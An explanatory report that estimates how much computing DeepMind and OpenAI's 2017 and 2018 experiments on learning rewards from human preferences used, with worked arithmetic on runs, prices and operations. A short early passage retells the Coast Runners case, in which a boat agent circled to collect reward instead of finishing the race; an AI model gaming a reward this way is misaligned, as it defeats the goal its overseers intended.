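# How much compute DeepMind's 2017–2018 experiments in learning rewards from human preferences needed

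## What were the experiments, and what would it mean to depend on a laboratory's compute?

Learning from human preferences means training a computer program on a task by having people judge samples of its behaviour, instead of having a programmer write a formula to score it. Two studies brought the method to the large neural networks of the late 2010s. Researchers at OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London published the first in June 2017, and a team led from DeepMind published the second in November 2018. The method later became a standard step in training chatbots. Because this early work was done at two well-funded companies, one can ask whether the results needed computing power that only such companies had.

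### Reinforcement learning and its test beds

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated body. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a number that is higher when the agent is doing better. The policy is the neural network that chooses the actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward, through trial and error on a large scale. In the earlier of the two studies, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

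Simulation makes it practical to collect that much experience. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and presents each one as a reinforcement-learning problem. The observation is a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the action is one of 18 joystick inputs, and the reward is usually the change in score from one frame to the next. The emulator produces 60 frames a second in real time and up to 6,000 at full speed, so it can simulate a hundred hours of play in one hour. The software is free and came from the University of Alberta, so university departments had the same access to the games as companies. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes growing use of the platform and increasingly varied ways of measuring performance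 on it, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

In the Atari experiments discussed here, the agent makes one decision, called an agent step, every four frames. One second of play is 15 agent steps, and 50 million agent steps are 200 million frames.

The other test bed is MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics simulator that began at the University of Washington. The agent controls the joints of a simple figure, such as a single hopping leg, and the usual reward is a short formula based on positions, distances and velocities. The agent observes a list of numbers instead of an image, so the networks can be much smaller.

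### Why learn a reward from people?

A game score is easy to compute, but for some tasks it is unclear how to write a reward at all. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A formula that captures the goal only roughly can produce absurd behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. As DeepMind (2020) retells it, an agent steering a boat in the game Coast Runners earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle round hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

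Judging a behaviour is often easier than specifying it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the first study, compares the two approaches on a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function that made the robot flip. In their opinion, it flipped more elegantly when the reward was learned from about 900 human judgements, which took one person less than an hour.

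A person could instead record a demonstration for the agent to imitate. That works only if the person can perform the task, and few people can steer a many-jointed body unlike their own. A person could also act as the reward function and score every moment of the agent's behavior. For the backflip, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, so scoring all of it at normal speed would have taken about 70 hours, while the comparisons took less than one.

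### The training loop

Both studies close this gap with a second neural network, the reward model, which the 2017 paper calls the reward predictor. The reward model learns from a modest number of human judgements and then supplies a reward at every step. Training runs in a loop, as follows.

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy, and the software stores what happens.
2. The software picks two clips of one to two seconds and shows them side by side to a person, who answers that the left one is better, that the right one is better, or that they are equal. Each such answer is a preference label. If the person cannot tell, the software discards the pair.
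3. The software fits the reward model to the labels collected so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward. The changed policy produces new behaviour, and new clips come from that.

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links predicted rewards to choices between clips. Both papers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise comparisons, close in spirit to the Elo ratings of chess players. Write R(A) for the predicted rewards summed over every step of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

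P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose the sums are 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, the probability that a person prefers clip A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the gap between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 also give about 0.73. Equal sums give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer. If the person in the example chooses A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. Training reduces the total penalty over all labels, which raises the predicted reward of whatever tends to appear in the preferred clips.

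People also sometimes press the wrong key, so both teams assume that one answer in ten is random and replace P with 0.9P + 0.05. The example's 0.73 becomes 0.71, and no prediction can exceed 0.95. The penalty for a slip on an obvious pair is then at most −ln 0.05, about 3.0. Without the correction, the penalty would have no limit, and a few slips could distort the whole fit.

The method saves a lot of human attention. In a 2017 Atari run reported by Christiano and colleagues, people gave 5,500 labels, each comparing two clips of 25 agent steps, and the agent trained for 50 million steps. People therefore saw at most 5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 agent steps, or 0.55% of the agent's experience. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the same work, gives a lower figure of about 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues' figure of less than 1% fits the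 Atari calculation better.

The labels have to keep arriving while the agent trains. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless repeating volleys. The early labels covered only early behaviour, so the reward model's predictions were wrong for later behaviour. People therefore have to be available to label while the computers run, which makes the experiment harder to organise than one that collects all its data in advance.

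### The two studies

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight MuJoCo robot tasks (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant, Reacher, Pendulum and Double-pendulum) and seven Atari games (BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders). They trained the policy with established algorithms, TRPO (trust region policy optimization) on the robots and A2C (advantage actor-critic) on Atari, and blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not use it. People supplied 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per game. For comparison, the team trained some agents on the true reward and others on synthetic labels, which software computes from the true reward. With 700 labels, the robots came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. The Atari results were uneven. With human labels, the agent overtook A2C trained on the true reward in Enduro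 but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. Each human-label result is a single run, while the synthetic-label results average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. This matters because outcomes vary with the seed, the random starting point of a run. The team also taught three behaviours that had no reward function: the backflip, a Cheetah that runs on one leg, and an Enduro car that keeps level with the traffic. These are closest to the method's real purpose, though the evidence for them is video rather than a score.

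Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the preference formula and the basic design of the reward model and added demonstrations. They dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no recordings, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye to the remaining six games. In these three, an agent that explores at random rarely finds any reward. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. The agent first imitated these recordings, then trained for 50 million agent steps with DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), which keeps using the recordings throughout training. The team compared imitation alone, labels alone, both together, and both together with extra labels that the software made by ranking clips of the expert above clips of the early agent. The combined approach beat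 imitation in seven of the nine games and exceeded human performance in Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from labels without demonstrations. Most of these runs used synthetic labels, up to 6,800 per run, so the main scores assume a labeller who makes no mistakes. Human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research agenda for extending learned rewards to harder tasks, including some that people cannot judge without help. It contains no new experiments, and its two figures with data reproduce results from Ibarz and colleagues, so it adds nothing to the total compute.

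### Three levels of cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one of their Atari runs cost about $25, which almost anyone could pay. This is a run cost, the cost of the computing needed to train one agent once on one task. A paper's study cost is the cost of the computing for all the runs it reports. The number of runs is the number of tasks times the number of conditions compared times the number of seeds. Programme cost also includes unpublished development runs, failed ideas, and staff time.

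The third level is the hardest to work out from a published paper, but papers do give some evidence of it. Ibarz and colleagues list seven ideas and observations that brought no improvement. For example, they tried sharing parts of one network between the policy and the reward model, which made training unstable, and starting the reward model from a network already trained on photographs, which helped slightly in a few games. They do not state how many runs these attempts used. Christiano and colleagues also mention early experiments that led them to modify the basic method.

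An invented example shows how far apart the levels can be. A team trains agents on eight games under five conditions, with three seeds each. Each run uses one rented machine for a day, which costs $20. The team also makes three unpublished runs for every published one. Two researchers work on the project for six months at $6,000 a month each, and labellers work five hours per game at $10 an hour.

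| Level | Arithmetic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run cost | 1 machine-day × $20 | $20 |
| Study cost | 8 games × 5 conditions × 3 seeds = 120 runs, × $20 | $2,400 |
| Programme cost | 480 runs × $20 = $9,600; researchers 2 × 6 × $6,000 = $72,000; labelling 8 × 5 × $10 = $400 | $82,000 |

The run is cheap, but the programme costs 4,100 times as much, and machines account for about 12% of that total. If the run cost $2,000 and everything else stayed the same, machines would account for 93%, and the project would still be out of reach, but mainly because of computing costs. The total alone therefore doesn't show whether computing was the obstacle, so the estimates must separate three resources: machine time, engineering (designing, building and debugging the system) and human labour (the labels and the demonstrations).

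These resources can partly replace one another. Synthetic labels take no human time, and Ibarz and colleagues say they used them to run a large number of simulations. A team with many machines and few labellers can therefore use synthetic labels for averaged, well-controlled comparisons and reserve human labels for a few runs. A team with one machine and willing volunteers can collect human labels but lacks the compute for many runs.

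The dollar cost also leaves out waiting time. The hypothetical team's 480 runs would take about sixteen months on one machine, or 24 days on twenty. A university group might be able to pay the $9,600 and still fall behind other groups, because each failed idea would delay the next.

This report calls a compute requirement lab-scale if it exceeded what a university group could reasonably buy, rent or borrow, given the prices and hardware of 2017 and 2018. The answer may also depend on the purpose of the experiment. Checking that a Pong agent can learn from preference labels takes one run or a few, but showing that the method works across games and finding out which of its parts matter take something like the full study. The original researchers also needed compute for attempts that failed.

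## How much computing did the 2017 Atari and MuJoCo experiments use?

Christiano and colleagues give a computing cost only for a single Atari run, in a footnote. They trained on a virtual machine (a rented share of a computer in a data centre) with 16 CPUs and one Nvidia K80 GPU, a graphics processor that suits neural networks because it can do many multiplications at once. The machine cost about $700 a month on Google's cloud service and training took about a day, so they put the cost at about $25. They give no total for the study and no price for the robot runs. An estimate of those has to start from the number of runs and the paper's appendix, which describes the networks in enough detail to calculate how much arithmetic a run needed.

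### Is $25 a fair price for a run?

A month's rent of $700 is $23.33 a day, so $25 is a slight rounding up. Public prices suggest a somewhat higher figure. Google began renting out K80s in February 2017 at $0.70 an hour per GPU in the United States (Barrus 2017, *GPUs are now available for Google Compute Engine and Cloud Machine Learning*). The only price listing for the rest of the machine is a later one, *Google Compute Engine Machine Type n1-standard-16*, where 16 CPUs with memory start at $0.76 an hour. If the 2017 price was similar, a day cost 24 × ($0.70 + $0.76), or about $35.

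Renting by the month was cheaper, because Google gives a discount on machines that run continuously. The same listing has the 16-CPU machine at $388 a month with that discount. A K80 at $0.70 an hour adds $511 over a 730-hour month, for a total of about $900. NVIDIA reported that Google cut the price of the K80 to $0.45 an hour in November 2017, which brings the total to about $717. The $700 in the footnote is therefore a little low for the middle of 2017, but a run still cost about $25 to $35 at public prices. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, so the team may have paid less than an outside customer.

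The team's "one K80" was almost certainly a single GPU, which is half of a K80 board. Google rented out the board's two GPUs separately, each with 2,496 processors and 12 GB of memory. At these prices, renting both would have cost $1,022 a month before adding any CPUs, well above the footnote's $700.

### What the machine did for a day

The A2C algorithm plays 16 copies of the game in parallel, which matches the machine's 16 CPUs. The policy network outputs a probability for each joystick action and an estimate of how much reward is still to come. The agent takes five steps in each copy, and A2C then compares the reward that arrived with the estimate. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for actions that turned out worse. All 16 copies wait for this update before they continue. Each update uses 16 × 5 = 80 agent steps, so a run of 50 million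 steps contains 625,000 updates.

At 15 agent steps a second, 50 million steps are about 926 hours of play, or nearly 39 days. To finish in one day, the 16 copies together had to play about 39 times as fast as a person at the console, or about 2.4 times as fast per copy. Christiano and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the policy, to fall to zero over 80 million steps, but they stopped every run at 50 million. A run of 80 million steps would have cost about $40.

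The reward in these updates comes from an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the labels. The software rescales their predictions and averages them. It also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips people see. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the models disagree most, since a label should be most informative there.

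Meanwhile, the reward models trained in a separate process. On the team's hardware, this process typically handled one label for every ten agent steps, or 5 million labels per run, counting repeats. People supplied only 5,500 labels, so the process used each one about 900 times on average. It looped over a buffer of the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones still influenced training once the total had grown large.

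Because of this repetition, the reward models take a lot of compute to train even though they learn from so few judgements. Each label covers two clips of 25 agent steps, and the reward model scores every step in both. Training on five million labels therefore means scoring and learning from 250 million steps, five times as many as the agent plays in the whole run.

### The arithmetic of one run

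Almost all the computation in these networks consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Each multiply-add counts as two operations.

The reward model takes in four consecutive screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Its first four layers are convolutional, which means that each slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At every position, a filter multiplies each value under it by a weight and sums the products, then moves by a number of pixels called the stride. Each of these layers has 16 filters, so its number of multiply-adds is the number of positions times 16 times the number of weights in one filter.

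| Layer of the reward model | Arithmetic | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 filters, stride 3 | 26 × 26 positions × 16 × (7 × 7 × 4) | 2,119,936 |
| 5 × 5 filters, stride 2 | 11 × 11 positions × 16 × (5 × 5 × 16) | 774,400 |
| 3 × 3 filters, stride 1 | 9 × 9 positions × 16 × (3 × 3 × 16) | 186,624 |
| 3 × 3 filters, stride 1 | 7 × 7 positions × 16 × (3 × 3 × 16) | 112,896 |
| 64 fully connected units | 7 × 7 × 16 inputs × 64 | 50,176 |
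| Output, the predicted reward | 64 × 1 | 64 |
| Total | | 3,244,096 |

The paper gives the filter sizes, strides and number of filters. The number of positions is correct only if the filters stay inside the edges of the image. If the team instead padded the images with a border of zeros, there are more positions and the total rises to about 4.8 million.

Christiano and colleagues took the policy's design from a 2015 DeepMind paper by Mnih and colleagues, and its layers are larger than the reward model's. Three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters take 3.277, 2.654 and 1.806 million multiply-adds, and a fully connected layer of 512 units takes 1.606 million. The output layer adds very little, so the policy takes about 9.3 million multiply-adds per decision, nearly three times as many as one reward model takes per score.

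Training a network takes more arithmetic than using it, because the software must also work backwards through the layers to find out how each weight contributed to the error. A common rule of thumb is that this backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which computes the output, so training on one example takes about three times as much as making one prediction. With that rule, and with all three reward models processing every label, a run takes the following amount of arithmetic.

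| Part of the run | Arithmetic, in multiply-adds | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy chooses actions | 50 million × 9.34 million | 0.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Policy trains | 50 million × 9.34 million × 3 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reward models score the agent's steps | 50 million × 3 models × 3.24 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reward models train | 250 million × 3 models × 3.24 million × 3 | 14.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total | | 19.3 × 10¹⁵ |

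The total is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and training the reward models accounts for three quarters of it.

The least certain input is the number of reward models that process each label. Christiano and colleagues write that "the predictor" processes one label per ten steps, which could mean that each of the three models does so or that the three share the labels. If they share them, training the reward models takes 4.9 × 10¹⁵ operations, still about half of the run's total of 9.6 × 10¹⁵. The real figure may lie between these two cases because of how the team sampled the labels. Each model draws as many labels as there are in the database, but with replacement, so it draws some labels several times and misses a fraction 1/e, about 37%. Christiano and colleagues hold back the same fraction to check each model for overfitting, which means memorising the labels instead of learning a general rule.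 A check needs only the forward pass, so it takes a third as many operations per label as training.

The other corrections are smaller, and none of them changes the order of magnitude, which is 10¹⁶. The rule of three overstates the compute used to train the reward model by about a fifth, because the model's large first layer has no layer below it to pass the error back to. Padding the images would raise the total by about 40%. Before reinforcement learning begins, the reward models also train for 200 rounds on labels from an agent that acts at random. With 500 such labels, this adds 100,000 labels to the 5 million, or 2%. Choosing the pairs to show people adds less than 1%.

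### Does the arithmetic fill a day?

NVIDIA rates the full K80 board at up to 8.74 trillion operations a second (teraflops), so one of its two GPUs can do at most 4.37 trillion. At that speed, 1.93 × 10¹⁶ operations would take about 74 minutes, and the lower estimate would take about 37 minutes. The GPU therefore averaged between 3% and 5% of its peak speed over a full day.

The game emulator doesn't explain the gap either. At its top speed of 6,000 frames a second, one CPU would need a little over nine hours to produce a run's 200 million frames, and 16 CPUs would need about 35 minutes.

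Most of the day was probably spent waiting. A2C made about seven updates a second, and before each one the policy had to choose actions five times, for only 16 screens at a time. GPUs are efficient on large batches, and 16 small images leave most of a GPU's processors idle. The 16 copies of the game also have to wait for the slowest one, and the software must shrink screens, move data between CPUs and GPU, and share the GPU with the reward models. A more powerful GPU would have helped only in part. An older or smaller one might have slowed training less than its specifications suggest, but the paper contains no timings on other hardware to confirm this.

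### How many runs did the paper report?

The number of training runs depends on the number of seeds and conditions. Christiano and colleagues used three seeds on Atari and five on the MuJoCo robots, but only one wherever people gave the labels. Besides the true reward and human labels, they tried synthetic labels in three amounts on each task.

The paper gives 350, 700 and 1,400 labels for the robots and the same three numbers for Atari. The Atari numbers look like a copying error, because the results discussed just afterwards involve 3,300 synthetic labels, 40% fewer than the 5,500 human labels they are compared with. Only the number of different label amounts tested affects the compute, because an Atari agent trains for 50 million steps however many labels it receives. Testing one amount more or less would change the total by 21 runs.

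The paper also contains a large set of ablations. An ablation removes or changes one part of a method and trains again, to show how much that part matters. The team tried six changes:

- It picked pairs of clips at random instead of where the reward models disagree.
- It used one reward model in place of three, again with random pairs.
- It collected labels only at the start of training.
- It dropped the penalty on large weights and relied on dropout, the random switching-off of units, to prevent overfitting.
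- On the robots only, it compared single moments instead of clips.
- It fitted the reward model to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons.

All of these runs used synthetic labels. The count below assumes that the ablations covered every task and that the team reused the unmodified runs from its main results for comparison.

| Experiment | Atari runs | Robot runs |
|---|---|---|
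| True reward | 7 games × 3 = 21 | 8 tasks × 5 = 40 |
| Synthetic labels | 7 games × 3 levels × 3 = 63 | 8 tasks × 3 levels × 5 = 120 |
| Human labels | 7 games × 1 = 7 | 8 tasks × 1 = 8 |
| Ablations | 7 games × 5 changes × 3 − 1 = 104 | 8 tasks × 6 changes × 5 = 240 |
| Total | 195 | 408 |

The subtraction in the Atari column is for BeamRider, where the team averaged the last ablation on the list over two runs instead of three. If the team trained the unmodified agents again for the ablations, there were 21 more Atari runs and 40 more robot runs.

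The 195 Atari runs cost $4,875 at $25 each, or $6,825 at the list price of $35. Both totals assume that every run took a full day on the same machine. They are probably a little too high, because the 21 agents that trained on the true reward needed no reward models. The Enduro agent that learned to keep level with other cars adds almost nothing to the cost, because it trained for only 4 million frames.

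The seven runs with human labels, which support the paper's main claim about Atari, account for only $175 of the total. The main results took 91 runs and cost $2,275 in all, because they included averages over several seeds, comparisons with the true reward and tests with different numbers of labels. The ablations cost another $2,600, more than half of the Atari computing cost.

The 104 runs mostly showed which parts of the method a later team could leave out. Choosing pairs by how much the reward models disagreed made performance worse on some tasks, so one of the two reasons for training three models is weak. With a single reward model, a run needs about 0.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than half the higher estimate. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than fitting the true reward totals, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much between tasks and moments.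 The team also found that comparing single moments on these tasks would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. On Atari, where the team reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither comparisons nor true totals were consistently better. A group that only wanted to use the method could use these findings without repeating the runs.

### The robot experiments

There were about twice as many robot runs as Atari runs, but each needed much less computing. The reward model for a robot has two layers of 64 units. Judging from the code OpenAI published for its hand-written backflip reward, the Hopper model takes in 14 numbers, 11 observations and three joint commands. With 14 inputs, the network needs 14 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 5,056 multiply-adds for each score, about 640 times fewer than the Atari reward model.

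TRPO, the algorithm that trained the robots' policies, does more computation than A2C on each piece of experience. It collects a batch of experience, finds a direction to change the policy in, and limits the change so that the new policy still acts much like the old one. Working out that limit takes several extra passes over the data. The paper does not give the size of the robots' policy networks, but they were probably small too, in which case the extra passes would have taken little compute.

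The backflip gives an idea of the length of a run, with its 70 hours of simulated experience against 926 for an Atari agent. A clip of 1.5 seconds contained between 15 and 60 steps depending on the robot, or 10 to 40 steps a second, so 70 hours are between 2.5 and 10 million steps. Suppose the upper figure is right, and that the reward models again processed one label for every ten steps, which Christiano and colleagues report only for Atari. Training all three would then take

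1 million labels × 120 steps × 3 models × 5,056 × 3 = 5.5 × 10¹² multiply-adds

or about 10¹³ operations. The same part of an Atari run takes more than a thousand times as many. For a robot, the physics simulation probably took longer than the neural networks did, and it runs on ordinary CPUs.

Christiano and colleagues give no prices, so any cost estimate depends on how long a run lasted. The person who judged the backflip spent less than an hour on it while the simulation ran in the background. On the machine used for Atari, at about $1 an hour, all 408 robot runs would have cost about $400 if a typical run took one hour, or $10,200 if each took a full day. The small networks make the lower figure more plausible, though agents on the standard tasks may have trained for longer than the backflip agent, and the labels may have taken more than an hour to collect.

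The two halves of the study together cost roughly $5,300 if each robot run took an hour. The highest estimate from these inputs is about $21,000, which assumes that all 603 runs lasted a day at the list price of $35.

### Did computing already cost as much as the labels?

Christiano and colleagues argue that there is little left to gain from methods that need fewer labels, because computing already costs about as much as feedback from non-experts. Their footnote compares the $25 for computing with about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage.

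For one Atari run with human labels, computing and labelling did cost similar amounts, totalling $61. A method that needed half as many labels would save $18, or 30%, and one that needed none could save at most 59%. If computing is priced at its list price of $35, the two cost almost exactly the same. A saving of 30% is still worth having, so "diminishing returns" is fair only in comparison with what the reward model had already saved. If a person had watched and scored all 926 hours of play at the same wage, the labour would have cost about $6,700 a run, and computing would have been a tiny part of the total.

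The comparison is different for the paper as a whole, because only seven of the 195 full-length Atari runs used human labels. In total, the Atari runs needed about $250 of labour and $4,875 of computing, nearly twenty times as much. The paper's argument concerns someone who wants to train one agent, so these totals aren't evidence against it. But its footnote is a poor guide to what it cost to establish the method, because the controls and ablations needed machines and no labellers.

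For the robots, it is unclear whether labelling or computing cost more. A run needed less than an hour of labelling, worth about $7, and the computing may have cost anything from $1 to $25. The argument also depends on labels being cheap. If only a trained specialist can judge a task, an hour of feedback could cost many times the minimum wage, and reducing the number of labels would again be the best way to save money.

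In the conference proceedings version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues leave out the footnote and the argument that depends on it. The number of seeds behind each result is the same in both versions, so the count of runs is also the same.

### What the estimate leaves out

The count includes only runs whose results appear in the paper. The team may have needed few other runs to tune the reinforcement-learning algorithms, because it started with settings that already worked well on ordinary tasks and adjusted only the entropy bonus in TRPO. This bonus is a small extra reward that keeps the policy's actions varied, so it keeps exploring while the predicted reward changes. Other researchers had already done the computing needed to find the other settings.

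The reward model had no such history, so the team had to choose its layers, how strongly to regularize it, how fast to collect labels and how long to make the clips. Early experiments led to the ensemble, the overfitting check and the allowance for random answers, and the team tried several clip lengths before settling on one to two seconds. In most of these tasks an episode ends when the agent dies or falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal. The team changed the environments to remove those signals so that the labels would be the agent's only guidance, and agents trained on synthetic labels then had to learn a penalty instead. Any of these choices could have taken a handful of runs or a hundred, and the team did not report how many.

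The number of unpublished Atari runs is unknown. If there were three for every published run, the Atari computing would have cost $19,500, and if there were ten, about $54,000. The cost would pass $100,000 only with about twenty unpublished runs for every published one, or nearly 4,000 runs in all.

The 195 published runs would have taken six and a half months on one machine, or ten days on twenty.

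These costs also exclude salaries. At the made-up salary of $6,000 a month from the earlier example, paying one researcher for 25 days would cost as much as all the published Atari runs.

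## How much computing did the 2018 Atari experiments with demonstrations use?

Ibarz and colleagues don't state the hardware, price or training time for their 2018 experiments. They describe the training schedule in detail, though, and we can infer from their remark about how often people labelled clips that a run lasted about ten days. The 2017 Atari runs took one day and cost about $25 each. The 2018 study had about twice as many runs, each about ten times as long, so its computing probably cost around $100,000 at public prices, about twenty times as much as the Atari half of the 2017 study.

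### The training schedule

Each run has a short preparation phase and a long main loop.

| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrations | 20,000 policy batches of 32 recorded steps |
| Play, and label the first clips | 500 pairs of clips |
| Train the reward model | 50,000 batches of 16 pairs |
| Imitate again, now with predicted rewards | 60,000 policy batches |
| Main loop, 500 rounds | 100,000 agent steps, new labels, then 6,250 reward-model batches of 16 pairs |

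The agent imitates the demonstrations twice. The first round makes its play worth labelling, and the labels train the reward model. The second round repeats the imitation with rewards from that model, which now carry some information. The whole preparation phase adds less than 2% to the computing. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), the DeepMind paper that introduced the algorithm, used 750,000 batches of imitation, more than nine times as many.

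In each round of the main loop, the reward model stays fixed while the agent plays 100,000 steps, a little under two hours of game time. After 500 rounds the agent has played 50 million steps, the same number as in the 2017 experiments. The rate at which labels arrive halves by 5 million steps and falls to one eleventh of its starting value by the end.

The full schedule supplies 6,800 labels, and the team also tested schedules of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The appendix gives the same number of reward-model batches for all four, so a smaller schedule saves human time but not computing. The reward model trains on each label about 7,400 times on average with the full schedule and about 44,000 times with the smallest.

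### What changed from 2017

The biggest change was training the policy with DQfD, a form of Q-learning. The network estimates from the screen how much reward will follow each of the 18 joystick actions, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

Training moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward for the step plus 0.99 times the estimate for the best action on the next screen. For example, if the estimate for an action is 1.9, the predicted reward is 0.05 and the best next action is estimated at 2.0, the target is 0.05 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.03, so training raises the estimate from 1.9 towards 2.03. On recorded steps, an extra penalty pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the estimates for all the others.

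A2C learns from each step of play once and then discards it. DQfD keeps the latest million steps in a replay buffer, stores the demonstrations there permanently, and samples from both. It trains on 32 stored steps after every four steps of play, or eight for each new step.

The million steps in the replay buffer span ten rounds of the main loop. The reward model changes after every round, so a reward stored with an old step could be ten versions out of date. Ibarz and colleagues therefore stored no rewards. Whenever the software draws a batch, it scores the steps with the current reward model.

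The 2018 experiments also used a single reward model instead of the earlier ensemble of three. Choosing clips by how much the models disagreed did no better than choosing them at random, and the extra models slowed down training.

### How long did a run take?

In the runs with human labels, people worked through new clips about every six hours, which the appendix equates with about 12 rounds of the main loop. A round therefore took half an hour, and a run took

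500 rounds ÷ 12 × 6 hours = 250 hours

or 10.4 days. Both inputs are rounded. With 11 or 13 rounds in six hours, the result would be 273 or 231 hours.

This pace comes from the runs with human labels and may not apply to the others. If training stopped whenever clips were waiting for a person to label them, the 250 hours include idle time. At the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, the 6,300 labels would take only 8.4 hours, but waiting for someone to be available could have taken much longer. Runs with synthetic labels had no such waits and may have been faster.

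Rainbow, another DeepMind agent for Atari, provides a good check. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six improvements to basic deep Q-learning in *Rainbow*, four of which are also part of the 2018 agent. The two agents also share the same batch size, learning rate and interval between updates. Training Rainbow's very similar policy on the same amount of play, 200 million frames, took about ten days (240 hours) on a single GPU, without a reward model. Versions of Rainbow with one improvement removed differed in running time by less than 20%.

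*Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2021), from Google, gives a lower figure, roughly five days per game for Rainbow on a Tesla P100, a newer and faster GPU than the K80 used in the 2017 experiments. If the 2018 team had P100s and equally fast software, a run with synthetic labels could have taken little more than five days. The 250-hour estimate is therefore more likely too high than too low.

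### The arithmetic of one run

The reward model has the same layers as in 2017, so it still needs 3.24 million multiply-adds to score one step. The policy network is slightly larger than in 2017 and needs 10.96 million multiply-adds per decision. It has two parallel final hidden layers of 512 units each, one for evaluating the screen as a whole and one for comparing the actions.

Training the policy on one stored step takes about as much arithmetic as seven decisions. Training a network on one example usually takes as much as three decisions, and calculating DQfD's two targets takes as much as the other four. One target looks one step ahead and the other looks three steps ahead. For each target, DQfD runs the network once to pick the best later action and an older copy of the network once to value that action. The three-step target also needs the rewards of three steps, so the reward model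 scores three steps per example.

Over a run, the policy trains on 12.5 million batches of 32, or 400 million examples. The reward model trains on 50 million pairs (500 × 6,250 × 16). Each pair contains 50 steps, so the reward model scores and learns from 2.5 billion steps.

| Part of the run | Arithmetic, in multiply-adds | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy chooses actions | 50 million × 10.96 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
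| Policy trains | 400 million × 10.96 million × 7 | 61.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reward model scores replayed steps | 400 million × 3 × 3.24 million | 7.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Reward model trains | 2,500 million × 3.24 million × 3 | 48.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total | | 118.9 × 10¹⁵ |

The total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly six times the higher estimate for a 2017 run. The policy accounts for 53% of this and the reward model for 47%. Using three reward models instead of one would have almost doubled the total.

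The reward-model half probably took less time than the policy half. A reward-model batch contains 800 screens, enough to keep a GPU busy, while a policy batch contains 32, and the agent chooses its actions one screen at a time. At a quarter of the peak speed of a K80 GPU, training the reward model would take about a minute and a half of each half-hour round. This would explain why a run with a reward model took about as long as a Rainbow run without one.

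A run took ten days mainly because the agent made its 50 million decisions one after another. This also explains most of the difference in speed from 2017, when A2C played 16 copies of the game at once and took about 580 agent steps a second. DQfD played one copy and took about 56. Spread over 250 hours, the arithmetic would use only 3% of a K80 GPU's peak speed, much as in 2017.

### How many runs did the paper report?

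The main results cover nine games, four label schedules and three seeds. The first three set-ups in the table use synthetic labels. Training by imitation alone involves no gameplay, so those runs were short and the count excludes them.

| Set-up | Arithmetic | Full-length runs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 9 games × 4 schedules × 3 seeds | 108 |
| Labels and demonstrations | 9 × 4 × 3 | 108 |
| Labels, demonstrations and automatic labels | 9 × 4 × 3 | 108 |
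| Human labels and demonstrations | 9 games × 2 schedules × 1 run | 18 |
| Total | | 342 |

The main chart also shows agents that had only 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single episode. If the team ran this set-up on all four schedules, it adds 108 runs, for a total of 450. At 250 hours each, the runs took between 85,500 and 112,500 machine-hours in total.

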